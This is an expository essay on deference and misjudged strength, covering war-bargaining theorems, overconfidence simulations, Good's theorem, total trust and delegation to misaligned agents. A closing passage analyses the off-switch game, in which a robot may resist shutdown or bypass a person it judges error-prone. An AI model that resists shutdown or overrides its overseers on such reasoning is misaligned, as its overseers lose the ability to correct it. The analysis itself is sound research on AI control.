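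The ruler meets both conditions. When his officials say nothing because defeat is coming, he is too hopeful. But he has the same beliefs whenever he hears nothing, and those beliefs are right on average across all the situations he cannot rule out. If he is willing to fight when he hears nothing, the proof can use that average.

Fey and Ramsay give an example of what happens when the second condition fails. Two countries might fight in any of three situations, and in a fourth they stay at peace. Country 1 would win in one of the three (prior probability 3/8) and lose in the other two (1/4 each). It recognises the winning situation when it occurs. In either losing situation, it thinks it could be in that one or the winning one, but never considers the other losing one. It therefore puts its chance of victory at 60% when it is certain to lose. Averaged over the three situations, it expects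 to win 77% of its wars but wins only 43%. Country 2 cannot tell the three apart and correctly puts its own chance at 57%. If the alternative is an equal split of the prize and war costs each side less than 7% of the prize, both will choose to fight.

War starts even more easily when the first condition is broken. A country that has ruled out the possibility that its rival is stronger will not change its mind when the rival agrees to fight. The A that was certain of its own 95% accuracy had likewise ruled out the truth. The theorem therefore covers inattention and some wishful thinking, but not an agent whose model of the world excludes the possibility of a stronger opponent.

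The common prior is just as important. Fey and Ramsay show that any finite game between agents who make errors of inference is equivalent to one in which the agents reason perfectly but start from different priors, and vice versa. An agent who starts with a low enough estimate of a rival's strength can therefore reason perfectly and still go to war.

### Whether the weaker side can call off the fight

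Slantchev and Tarar object that the theorem prevents war by letting either side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In their example, neither side is uncertain about anything. Each side would win half the time, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1/4, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The settlement gives S 4/5 and D 1/5. D therefore prefers war, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules S can choose the settlement and D has to accept it.

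Economists first proved results of this kind for trade in risky assets. A trader who becomes suspicious of a buyer's eagerness can refuse to sell and keep what she has, but a state frightened of its enemy can avoid war only by offering terms that the enemy likes at least as much as fighting. Slantchev and Tarar add that eagerness is harder to interpret in a crisis. Agreeing to a trade shows that a trader expects to gain from it, whereas a threat of war may come from a strong state or from a weak one hoping for a better offer. A rival can learn from the threat only if making it carries a real risk of war, because otherwise weak states would threaten as readily as strong ones.

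Fey and Ramsay had criticised games with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Once D refuses, S knows that D is strong and would gladly offer more, but the rules do not allow a second offer. They argue that if the two sides had a hotline, S would call and prevent the war. Slantchev and Tarar test this by changing the game so that S can respond to every refusal with another offer, and D cannot start a war while S keeps making offers. There is then no war, but D also gains nothing. S is content with its current share and has no reason to concede unless a refusal might lead to war, so it keeps making unacceptable offers.

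S might also remain too optimistic to prevent a war even if it could make a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar add a third type of D, so that D wins 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. If the three types are equally likely and war costs each side 0.1, S starts with the lowest offer, 0.15. If D refuses, S learns that D is not weak, but still thinks D is equally likely to be moderately strong or very strong. If S could then make one final offer, it would offer 0.4, which a moderately strong D would accept, but a very strong D would refuse again and fight.

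Slantchev and Tarar also disagree with Fey and Ramsay about what counts as optimism. Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic when the probability it assigns to D being strong is below k, and call D optimistic when D is strong. On these definitions, war occurs in their two-type game exactly when both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that this is true by definition, since k is the belief below which S makes offers that a strong D refuses. They also point out that D knows the true odds, so it is well informed rather than optimistic. If D has even slight doubts about S's strength, a weak D will sometimes refuse and fight as well, so war no longer occurs only when both sides are optimistic. But these extra wars become rarer as D's doubts shrink, so the criticism affects the definition of optimism more than the mechanism that leads to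 war.

In Fey and Ramsay's bargaining game, a weak state can end up fighting a strong one. Each side is equally likely to be weak or strong, and knows only its own type. Suppose a strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, equals fight evenly, and war costs each side 0.05 of the prize. A weak state making an offer could keep at most 0.25 if its rival were strong and knew it was facing a weak state. If it asks for more, it can keep almost 0.55 when the rival is also weak, and expects 0.15 from war when the rival is strong, for an average of about 0.35. It therefore asks for more, and if the rival is strong, the rival refuses and the weak state fights a war it has a 20% chance of winning. The weak state knew there was an even chance of this, so it did not underestimate its rival.

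The theorem applies to a contest that either party can decline, such as a bet or a duel. Your opponent's acceptance is a warning that comes in time for you to withdraw. The offer game applies to a contest that one party can force on the other. In that game, S's warning is D's refusal, which comes too late for S to withdraw.

### Conflicts that one side can start alone

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, drop the requirement that both sides choose war. Two countries can keep an equal split, worth 1/2 to each, or either can attack. Each country belongs to one of three equally likely types and knows only its own. Type A can attack with a new weapon, type B can only defend against that weapon, and type C can do neither. The table shows each type's chance of winning.

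| Own type | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 50% | 37% |

Fey and Ramsay call a country optimistic if, knowing only its own type, it expects to do better by fighting than by keeping its half of the prize. If the damage from war to each side is worth less than 1/15 of the prize, types A and B are optimistic and type C is not. In the only equilibrium, type A attacks and the others do not. Two countries of type B therefore stay at peace although both are optimistic, and a country of type A goes to war with one of type C although the second is not optimistic.

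B has a good reason to disregard its 57% chance of winning. Its decision matters only if the other country is not going to attack anyway, and in that case the other country is a B or a C. B has an even chance against either of them, so by attacking it would gain nothing and suffer the damage of a war. Its whole advantage is against A, which will attack whatever B does. Fey and Ramsay compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where a winning bidder should realise that everyone else thought the item was worth less. If B overlooks this, it will start wars that it expects to benefit from but that leave it worse off on average.

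The same reasoning can lead pessimists to war when the odds are different. Suppose A and B each beat C 65% of the time, and every other pairing is even. A and B then win 55% of the time on average. If war costs between 0.05 and 0.15, no type is optimistic, and peace is one equilibrium. In another equilibrium, every A and every B attacks, and war breaks out in eight pairings out of nine. If an A or B expects every other A and B to attack, it can keep the peace by holding back only when it faces a C, so it attacks because it would beat a C 65% of the time.

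For conflicts of this kind, Fey and Ramsay prove that if at least one type of one country is optimistic, every equilibrium in which countries do not randomise carries some risk of war. If no type is optimistic, a peaceful equilibrium exists. They also show that whenever war occurs in an equilibrium without randomising, it occurs in at least one situation where the two sides are not both optimistic. This remains true for agents like the ruler who ignores silence. A weaker agent can therefore cause a conflict by itself, even when its rival has judged the balance of power correctly and would have preferred peace.

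### When overconfidence spreads

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, note that overconfident players in wargame experiments make more unprovoked attacks, and that states have lost many of the wars they started. They also discuss a suggestion from evolutionary biology that overconfidence may persist because it benefits agents overall, leading them to take chances that succeed often enough to make up for the failures.

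Misjudged strength could lead to conflict in a contest where two agents each decide separately whether to claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that agent gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger agent takes the prize. If neither does, the prize goes to waste. Each agent knows its own strength but estimates its rival's with some error, and it claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger. An overconfident agent adds a fixed amount to its own strength before comparing.

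Overconfidence can help an agent only if agents also misjudge their rivals' strength. If everyone saw everyone else's strength perfectly, an overconfident agent's extra claims would all be against stronger rivals, who would also claim the prize and win it. When agents make errors, some stronger rivals overrate the overconfident agent and back down.

Consider an unbiased agent among other unbiased agents, whose strengths vary much more than their errors do. It judges itself exactly equal to its rival, so it cannot decide whether to claim. Half the time, the rival will not claim and the prize is free. The other half, the rival will fight. A rival that is willing to fight is probably the stronger one, so our agent will win only a quarter of these fights. On average, claiming the prize is worth

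r/2 + (r/4 − c)/2 = 5r/8 − c/2,

which is positive if the prize is worth more than 0.8 times the cost of fighting. Above this ratio, a slightly overconfident newcomer does better than the unbiased agents around it, because it makes claims that they only just decide against. Below this ratio, a slightly underconfident newcomer does better. Selection leaves an unbiased population alone only if the ratio is exactly 0.8.

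Overconfidence also limits itself, because as it spreads, fewer rivals back down and an extra claim is more likely to lead to a fight with a stronger agent. If errors follow a normal distribution, the bias settles at about half their standard deviation when the prize is worth twice the damage from fighting, and at about one standard deviation when it is worth five times the damage. In the first case, agents fight about twice as often as unbiased agents would and leave about a third as many prizes unclaimed. The extra fights do the population more damage than the extra prizes are worth. Agents would therefore do better on average if none were overconfident, but an agent that gave up its bias while the others kept theirs would do worse.

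Johnson and colleagues' computer simulation also includes territory, many neighbours and growth. About 50 states share a grid of 900 provinces, and each province yields one unit of resources per turn. A state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor, α, when it decides whether to attack, but it sees its neighbours' resources accurately. A state with an α of 4 therefore thinks it is stronger than any neighbour with less than four times its resources. Each turn, a state attacks the neighbour it thinks it is most likely to defeat, if it puts its chance of winning above 50%. Actual resources and some luck determine the outcome, and the winner takes one province. The median α starts at 1, so the population as a whole is initially unbiased.

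Overconfident states came to dominate, although Johnson and colleagues had hypothesized that they would die out because they fight extra wars, always against stronger opponents. Over 200 runs, the median α of the surviving states rose well above 1, and in one typical run it settled at around 4. States with an extremely high or very low α did badly.

The paper gives three reasons why overconfident states can do better than unbiased ones. First, they fight more wars. Many of them are destroyed, but a few win several wars in a row, and each conquest gives them more resources for the next. Second, they tend to attack the same weak neighbour at the same time, which forces it to divide its defences. Third, overconfidence helps when states attack only if they think their chance of winning is well above 50%, because unbiased states then pass up many wars that they would probably win. If states will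 attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states benefit instead.

These results describe the states that survived to the end of a run, and in most runs only one did. A typical overconfident state may still be worse off for its bias, just as most people who buy lottery tickets lose money even though a few win. The simulation also has no defensive alliances, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge would help weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence.

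### The price of losing to a much stronger rival

Fey and Ramsay's theorems allow the cost of war to vary with the balance of power, but in all the worked games above, the loser forfeits the prize and bears a fixed cost, however much stronger the winner is. In the offer game, fighting a strong D leaves S only c_D + c_S, or 0.2, worse off than satisfying it would. This difference is the same whether D would win 70% of the time or 90%, because the generous offer already concedes D's advantage.

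Suppose instead that a defeat also destroys something else of S's that is worth 1, as much as the whole prize. The threshold in the original example then falls from 67% to 31%. The S that believes there is a 50% chance of facing a strong D now makes the generous offer, and its underestimate does no harm. But an S that puts the chance at 20% still makes the low offer. If the true chance is 80%, its expected payoff is -0.24, compared with 0.4 from the generous offer. The mistake reduces its expected payoff by 0.64, eight times as much as before.

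Overconfidence is also less advantageous when defeat is more damaging. In the contest over a prize worth twice the cost of fighting, a slightly overconfident newcomer loses its edge over unbiased agents once the loser of a fight forfeits a further amount equal to the prize. In Johnson and colleagues' simulation, a defeated state usually gives up a single province, however strong its opponent was. If it loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent states with the same α, so any overconfidence persists in them.

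## Decision theory on when to defer to a better judge

An agent can lose by underrating someone even when there is no conflict. It may reject good advice, or keep a decision that a better judge would have made well on its behalf. Decision theory treats these as separate mistakes because only delegating gives the choice to someone else.

### Listening before deciding

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with coherent beliefs and preferences never expects to do worse by collecting free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, writes that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

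Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance of oil under a field. Drilling gains it 10 if there is oil and loses it 10 if there is none, so drilling would lose 2 on average and the company does not drill. A geologist who is right 90% of the time then offers a free report. She will report oil 42% of the time, correctly in 36% of all cases and wrongly in 6%. If the company drills only when she reports oil, it gains 3 on average (0.36 × 10 − 0.06 × 10).

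In the general proof, an agent that decides now must choose one act to cover every report, while an agent that waits can choose the best act for each. The second agent could choose the same act every time, so waiting cannot leave it worse off. It gains nothing only if no report would change its decision. For example, if the geologist were right 60% of the time or less, the company would have no reason to drill whatever she reported. A company that wrongly believes this about a geologist who is right 90% of the time will see no point in reading her report, and will give up an average gain of 3 without breaking any rule of rational choice.

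Good's theorem assumes that reading the report takes no money, time or effort, that reading it does not change the facts the decision depends on, and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that the agent still makes the decision after reading the report. If the geologist decides whether to drill, she may drill in cases where the company would not have drilled after reading her report.

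### Experts who doubt themselves

That gap closes if the company would adopt the geologist's probabilities as soon as it learned them, since she would then choose exactly what it would have chosen. Philosophers call this principle Reflection. Demski's definition of deference applied it to a single claim, and the full version covers all of the expert's opinions at once. If π stands for your probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, then

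π(· | P = ρ) = ρ.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection is too strong. Suppose you want to defer to the better of two doctors, Ames and Brand, but don't know which one that is. Ames is 70% confident that she is the better one, and Brand is 60% confident that he is. If you learn that the better doctor holds Ames's opinions, you know that Ames is the better doctor. Reflection then requires you to adopt all her opinions, including her 30% doubt that she is the better one, so you would have to doubt what you just learned. Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if she is not certain that she is the expert. Nobody can satisfy Reflection while allowing that the expert might be modest, yet people sensibly defer to modest experts all the time.

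Several philosophers have proposed that you should instead adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Ames would then be certain, and so could you. But this version is too weak. Suppose each doctor is 80% confident that the other is better. Either would correct the mistake if told the truth, so the revised principle lets you defer to whichever is better. Yet if you let the better doctor bet your money on which of them is better, she will bet on the other one, and you will lose every time.

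### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. In their sense, you defer to an expert if you would rather let her make any decision for you than make it yourself, assuming that she wants what you want. They then show which beliefs about the expert this requires. You must have total trust in her, which means that for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_you(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

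For example, if you learn that she expects a well to earn at least 5, you must expect it to earn at least 5 too. You don't have to match her estimate exactly, so total trust leaves room for modest experts. If you learn that the better doctor gives Ames at least a 70% chance of being the better one, you become certain that it is Ames, which total trust allows because certainty is more than 70%.

Their main theorem is that you totally trust an expert if and only if, in every decision problem, you expect her choice to be at least as good as yours. They also prove that both conditions are equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on any reasonable measure of accuracy. The expert can be your own future self. If you do not totally trust the opinions you will have tomorrow, a bookmaker can offer you one set of bets today and another tomorrow that you will accept,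 even though together they are certain to lose you money.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* illustrates the theorem with a world that you think is equally likely to be in state *a* or state *b*. The expert assigns 80% probability to *a* when the state is *a*, and 90% to *b* when it is *b*. You have to bet on one state, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong, so either bet is worth 0 to you. In state *a* the expert expects 0.6 from betting on *a*, and in state *b* she expects 0.8 from betting on *b*. She therefore bets correctly in both states, so letting her choose is worth 1 to you.

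The expert in this example is underconfident, and delegating to her wastes some of what she knows. Suppose you are offered a bet that wins 1 in state a and loses 5 in state b. She turns it down even in state a, where it is certain to win, because she expects to lose 0.2. You would have turned it down too, so delegating leaves you no worse off. If you could hear her opinion and then choose yourself, you would know the state and could take the bet whenever it wins.

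Overconfidence does more damage. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on half of all days and a 10% chance on the rest, but it rains on only 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Total trust fails because you should give rain only a 70% chance when you learn that she gives it at least 90%. You should therefore not let her choose for you between 0.89 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. On the days when she forecasts 90% she takes the ticket, which is worth 0.7, and on other days she takes the money. Delegating is worth about 0.80 on average, less than the 0.89 you would get by always taking the money. Dorst and colleagues use this kind of choice to prove half of their theorem. Whenever total trust fails at some threshold t, you would do better not to let the expert choose between the quantity and a fixed amount just below t.

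It still makes sense to let the same forecaster make other decisions. If the fixed amount is 0.6, delegating is worth 0.65, more than you could get without a forecast. If you can hear her forecast and read her 90% as 70%, you will choose well in both cases.

Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question is not enough, even if you also trust her answers about what would be true under any assumption. Dorst had conjectured that the two together were enough, but he and his colleagues later found a counterexample. The table shows it, along with a bet that you can accept or decline.

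| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | +29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Your probabilities | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| Expert's probabilities in state 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% | +6.90 |
| Expert's probabilities in state 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% | +0.30 |
| Expert's probabilities in state 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | +0.60 |

You trust this expert on every claim about which state is actual. But she will accept the bet in all three states, and you expect to lose it. You therefore don't totally trust her, because total trust covers quantities, such as the payoff of a bet, as well as claims that are true or false.

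### One strong judge against several weaker ones

Total trust compares you with one expert, but an agent often hears from several judges who disagree. Nitzan and Paroush's rule gives a judge who is right with probability p a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The rule uses logarithms because the odds from independent judges multiply, so their logarithms add. A judge who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer he gives by 7/3, and one who is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9. A judge who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so his answer counts as evidence for the opposite.

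If judges make independent errors, three who agree and are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 2.54 in log-odds, more than the 2.20 of one judge who is right 90% of the time. When all three contradict the stronger judge, they are right about 59% of the time. This happens on only 6% of questions, so siding with them in those cases raises accuracy from 90% to just 91%. A majority vote of the three weaker judges alone would be right only 78% of the time.

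Even this small advantage depends on the weaker judges making independent errors. Suppose that on some questions all three repeat the same textbook, which is also right 70% of the time. If they do this on more than about one question in 21, we should side with the stronger judge even when all three disagree with her. If they do it on one question in ten, no number of such judges could outweigh her. Adding more judges makes independent agreement rarer, so a unanimous answer is more likely to have come from the textbook.

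Deference can create the same problem. If the first of the three judges speaks and the other two defer to him, their unanimous answer carries the weight of one judge, 0.85, although it appears to carry 2.54. Anyone using their opinions therefore needs to know what each judge thought before he heard the others.

### When the better judge wants something else

So far we have assumed that the expert wants what you want. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* also considers agents whose values differ from those of the principal, the person they decide for. It weighs an agent's accuracy and values together with its reach, the range of problems and options open to it.

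In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she chooses for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob has more information, because he sees one of the two amounts that are not in the box before choosing. If he shared Alice's preferences, he would leave the box shut after seeing the 8 and open it otherwise, and she would average 2.33. But Bob values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If he values it at 4 more, he always opens it, and she averages 2. If he values it at 3 less, he opens it only after seeing the −5, and she averages 1.83. Delegating therefore gives her 1.92 on average, so she should choose for herself. Bob's information would raise her average by 0.33 if he shared her preferences, but the difference in their preferences lowers it by 0.42.

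In another example the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice on her own leaves it shut. Bob again learns one value that the box does not contain, but he cares about the square root of a gain or loss, so a loss of $400 worries him less than it should. He opens the box in some cases where Alice would not, but still earns her about $23 on average before any fee. The paper concludes that Alice should delegate even if she pays Bob $50. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's scoring counts the fee as money saved whenever Bob leaves the box shut, although Alice pays it either way. After the fee, she would lose about $27 on average.

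Reach can be a reason for Alice to defer to Bob even if he knows no more than she does and wants the same things. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes, worth 0.67 each on average if she opens only those worth opening. Bob has access to those three and two better ones, so his average is 1.9. Alice would still gain by deferring to him if he kept less than 1.23 per box. She could even gain by delegating to someone who wants to harm her, if his worst option is better for her than her best. Wider reach can also be a reason not to defer, since it may bring worse problems and more harmful options.

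Delegating every decision requires much more than delegating one kind. The paper considers an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values, and assumes a rich enough set of possible acts. It proves that you should be willing to delegate every decision to this agent only if you would come to share its preferences once you learned exactly what it believes and wants. If you would still disagree about any two acts, however much the agent knows, someone could construct a choice that mattered only when the agent had those beliefs and values, and you would rather make that choice yourself.

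Most delegation is narrower. As Dorst and colleagues note, you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* shows how much you can disagree with an agent and still have reason to delegate to it narrowly. An agent gives rain either a 60% or a 40% chance, and you think it is so underconfident that rain is certain when its forecast is 60% and impossible when its forecast is 40%. You should let it handle any simple bet on rain, although you would disagree with many of its choices once you knew its forecast. If a bet costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it rains, the agent will decline it even on a day when rain is certain, but you would have declined it too without the forecast.

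### Authority and information in organisations

Economists have studied the same trade-off between managers and subordinates. Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is control over the decision in practice. A manager who knows nothing about a project will usually approve what an informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority. In their model, delegation becomes attractive when the subordinate is well informed and wants much the same as the manager. The subordinate must make an effort to get information, and may not bother if he expects to be overruled. Dessein (2002) instead assumes that the subordinate already has the information but may not report it honestly, and asks how the best arrangement depends on the gap between the subordinate's aims and the manager's.

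A calculation shows why the manager may not be able to keep the decision and simply ask the subordinate how much to order. Suppose the right size for an order is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the manager's loss is the square of the error. The subordinate knows the right size but always wants to order 0.1 more.

| Arrangement | What happens | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|
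| Manager decides alone | She orders 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Manager asks, then decides | She orders 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 |
| Subordinate decides | He orders 0.1 too much | 0.010 |

If the manager believed the subordinate's figure, he would add 0.1 to it, and if she corrected for this, he would add more. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the right size is above or below 0.3. At exactly 0.3 he wants an order of 0.4, which is halfway between the two orders she might place, so he has no reason to mislead her about which side of 0.3 it lies on. She does better by letting him decide and accepting his bias. This holds until his bias reaches about 0.29, above which she should decide alone.

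Both models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* considers unrealistic for AI systems. Uncertainty about the bias can reverse the decision. If the manager knows that the subordinate wants to order 0.25 too much, she should delegate, at a loss of 0.063. If his bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the average is the same, but delegating would lose her 0.125, so she should decide alone. The off-switch game applies a similar trade-off to a machine that can let a person overrule it.

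### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about how a weaker agent should use a better judge's opinion, even when both want the same thing. Zagzebski holds that the opinion should replace the agent's own reasoning, while Elga holds that the agent should weigh the two together. In the earlier example of A and B, which view A followed affected its confidence but never its answer.

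Weighing and replacing give different results when A finds some questions much easier than others. Suppose A is right 98% of the time on the fifth of questions it finds clear and 63% of the time on the rest, while B is right 90% of the time on both. A's overall accuracy is still 70%. If A overrules B only on the clear questions, it gets about 92% of all answers right, compared with 90% if it always defers. But if A is right on only 85% of the questions that seem clear to it, overruling B on them lowers its overall accuracy to 89%. Weighing therefore beats replacing only if A is right more often than B on the questions that seem clear to A, and A may not be able to tell whether it is.

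An agent that keeps relying on its own reasons can also reason in a circle. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes this danger, which philosophers call bootstrapping. You believe something, someone warns you that your reasoning is unreliable, and you conclude from your original belief that the warning must be misleading. You could dismiss every warning this way. Christensen proposed a rule against bootstrapping, which requires you to assess a challenge to a belief without relying on the reasoning behind it. The A that overrated itself and blamed B for their disagreements broke this rule, because it judged B by the answers in dispute.

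### The dispute over epistemic modesty

Defenders of a strong form of epistemic modesty hold that you should never give an opinion extra weight because it is yours. Suppose two equally reliable doctors study the same scan, and one is 90% confident that it shows a fracture while the other is 50% confident. A bystander who knows nothing about scans, but knows the doctors are equally reliable, should settle on 70%. The doctors also know they are equally reliable, so defenders argue that each doctor should settle on 70% too.

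Where experts largely agree, strong modesty tells an outsider to adopt their view, even if she has found what looks like a decisive objection, because the experts have probably heard it already. If she shows that they are biased, she must still show that she is better placed to judge, since she may have the same bias. A theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to support modesty. If two perfectly rational agents have a common prior, and their probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. So when people who share a prior have a lasting disagreement of this kind, someone has reasoned badly. But the theorem does not identify who, so it gives the better reasoner no reason to move halfway towards the other's view.

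Critics of modesty object that you usually have evidence about how reliable your opinion is. You may have scored your forecasts for years, or have checked the experts' argument and found the error. A strictly modest person would set this evidence aside and put herself in the same class as everyone who thinks their own reasoning is good, including many cranks. A Bayesian has no reason to ignore evidence that distinguishes her from them. Defenders reply, correctly, that cranks also think they are exceptional, but few cranks have a long record of accurate predictions that others can check.

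Critics also point out that a modest person has to decide whom to defer to. For example, most of humanity gives one answer on whether God exists, and most leading scientists give another. If she is allowed to choose between these groups, she is already relying on her own judgement where it matters most.

Strong modesty also seems to undermine itself. Few philosophers who work on disagreement accept it, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. Some defenders exempt modesty from its own advice, noting that many other theories of reasoning also run into trouble when applied to themselves. The exception is awkward, but it does not affect the narrower advice to trust a doctor about a scan.

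If everyone in a community deferred, they would also stop finding new evidence, and their agreement would count for little, as with the judges who repeat the same textbook. The usual solution is to keep two opinions. You report and further investigate the one your own reasoning suggests, and you act on the one you reach after taking everyone's views into account. A researcher can then spend years on a theory she thinks is probably wrong, while still following the consensus with her patients or clients.

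### When a reliable critic should not have the last word

Agolli examines a case in which the better judge seems to be part of the agent. An AI agent finds a software security flaw through a sound inference. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that such investigations are usually faulty, but does not identify an error. The part of the agent that assesses its own work accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion. The agent is then epistemically akratic, meaning it believes something while judging that belief unjustified. Many designers would want the agent to drop any conclusion that its self-assessment rejects.

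Agolli tests this policy on 1,000 conclusions that have all received such warnings. The reasoning is unsound for 900 of them and sound for the other 100. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each unsound conclusion it keeps. Agolli also gives the agent an internal signal that its self-assessment cannot use, which is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones.

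| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Drop everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Keep it if the signal is present and the self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 | +37 |

An agent without the signal should therefore give in to every warning. An agent with the signal does better by sometimes resisting, even though the self-assessment classifies 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly. The self-assessment would overrule the agent in 101 cases, but the agent's reasoning was sound in 57 of them.

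This seems less surprising once we score the agent on the same scale. It handles 950 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly by following its signal, so it is a better judge than its self-assessment. When two judges answer the same yes-or-no questions, the more accurate one is right in most of their disagreements, however their errors are related. The example therefore fits the usual advice to follow the more reliable judge, but a critic who is right 92% of the time may not be that judge.

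The self-assessment is still useful. Of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps, 44% of those that fail the self-assessment are unsound, compared with only one of the 39 that pass. If each check takes a fifth of a point off the agent's score, the agent should check the conclusions that fail before reporting them and report the rest unchecked. A warning can therefore justify checking a conclusion even when it doesn't justify abandoning it. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that a current AI system has such a signal.

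### Choosing whom to defer to

Good's theorem and total trust both take A's opinion of B as given, so A has to judge B before it can use either. Sceptics about deference argue that this leads to a regress. A layman would need medical knowledge to tell which doctor is better, and if he had it he would not need the doctor. He could ask someone else to choose a doctor, but then he would have to judge that person's competence. Qualifications are easy to recognise but may not indicate reliability, so relying on them does not clearly help.

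A can learn more from outcomes than the objection implies. Someone who can't forecast the weather can still see whether it rained. In the earlier example, B wins about 79% of its disagreements with A, so there is a 94% chance that B will win most of the first five. Five disagreements take about 15 questions on average, and A can keep this count without knowing the subject. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* suggests a similar procedure, in which a principal learns by repeated trial whether to decide for herself or delegate. It reports that preliminary simulations converge on the better choice, but warns that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

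When nobody sees the outcomes, the objection is harder to answer. Two judges who only compare answers cannot tell which of them is better, but a third judge changes this. As before, the edges over guessing (2p − 1) of any two judges with independent errors multiply to 2a − 1, where a is their rate of agreement. Suppose C is right 80% of the time. A and B then agree on 66% of questions, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 74%, so the three products are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.48. A can calculate that

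(B's edge)² = 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.64.

B's edge is therefore 0.8, which means B is right 90% of the time. A can use the same method to find that its own accuracy is 70%. A needs no answer key, and all it has to assume about the judges' ability is that they do better than guessing.

But A must also assume that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose B and C are each right only 55% of the time and agree with each other on 95% of questions because they learned from the same bad textbook. Each of them agrees with A on 52% of questions. The same calculation gives B and C an accuracy of about 97% and A an accuracy of 52%. A would therefore defer to them, even though A is the best judge of the three. A can avoid this mistake without knowing the subject, but only if it finds out where B and C got their answers.

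## Models of machines that defer to people

A machine that works for a person also has to choose between its own judgement and hers, but its designers can decide in advance how it will choose. Much of the theory starts with the question of whether such a machine would let people turn it off. Almost any goal gives it a reason not to, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". That reason disappears if the machine's only goal is to give the person what she wants and it estimates that she knows better than it does what that is.

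### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this idea into a game between a person and a robot. The robot has an action in mind that would be worth U to the person. She knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only probabilities for it. The robot has no aims besides hers, so the conflicts of interest between managers and subordinates do not arise. It moves first and has three options:

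- It can act at once, bypassing her, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. She then either lets it act, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 to a person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.2 on average. A rational person blocks the action whenever it would harm her, so waiting for her decision yields 0.6 on average. The robot therefore gains 0.4 on average by letting her decide.

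In general, the gain over the robot's next best option is the smaller of the average harm she would prevent (0.4 here) and the average benefit she would let through (0.6). Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting for a rational person. It gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. The proof resembles Good's theorem about free evidence, with her decision as the evidence.

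The result depends on the link between her decision and U. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, the robot would have no reason to leave it connected. So the robot has to treat a person's decision to switch it off as a sign that its plan was bad.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler does not.

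To see where the line falls, suppose the person judges the action correctly with probability a, whether it is good or bad. In the example above, waiting yields

0.6a − 0.4(1 − a) = a − 0.4,

so the robot should wait only if a is above 0.6. If she is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.4. But a robot that thinks she is right only 55% of the time expects 0.15 from waiting, so it acts and forgoes 0.2. The opposite mistake costs less here. If she is right 55% of the time and the robot believes 80%, it waits and gets 0.15, when acting would have given it 0.2.

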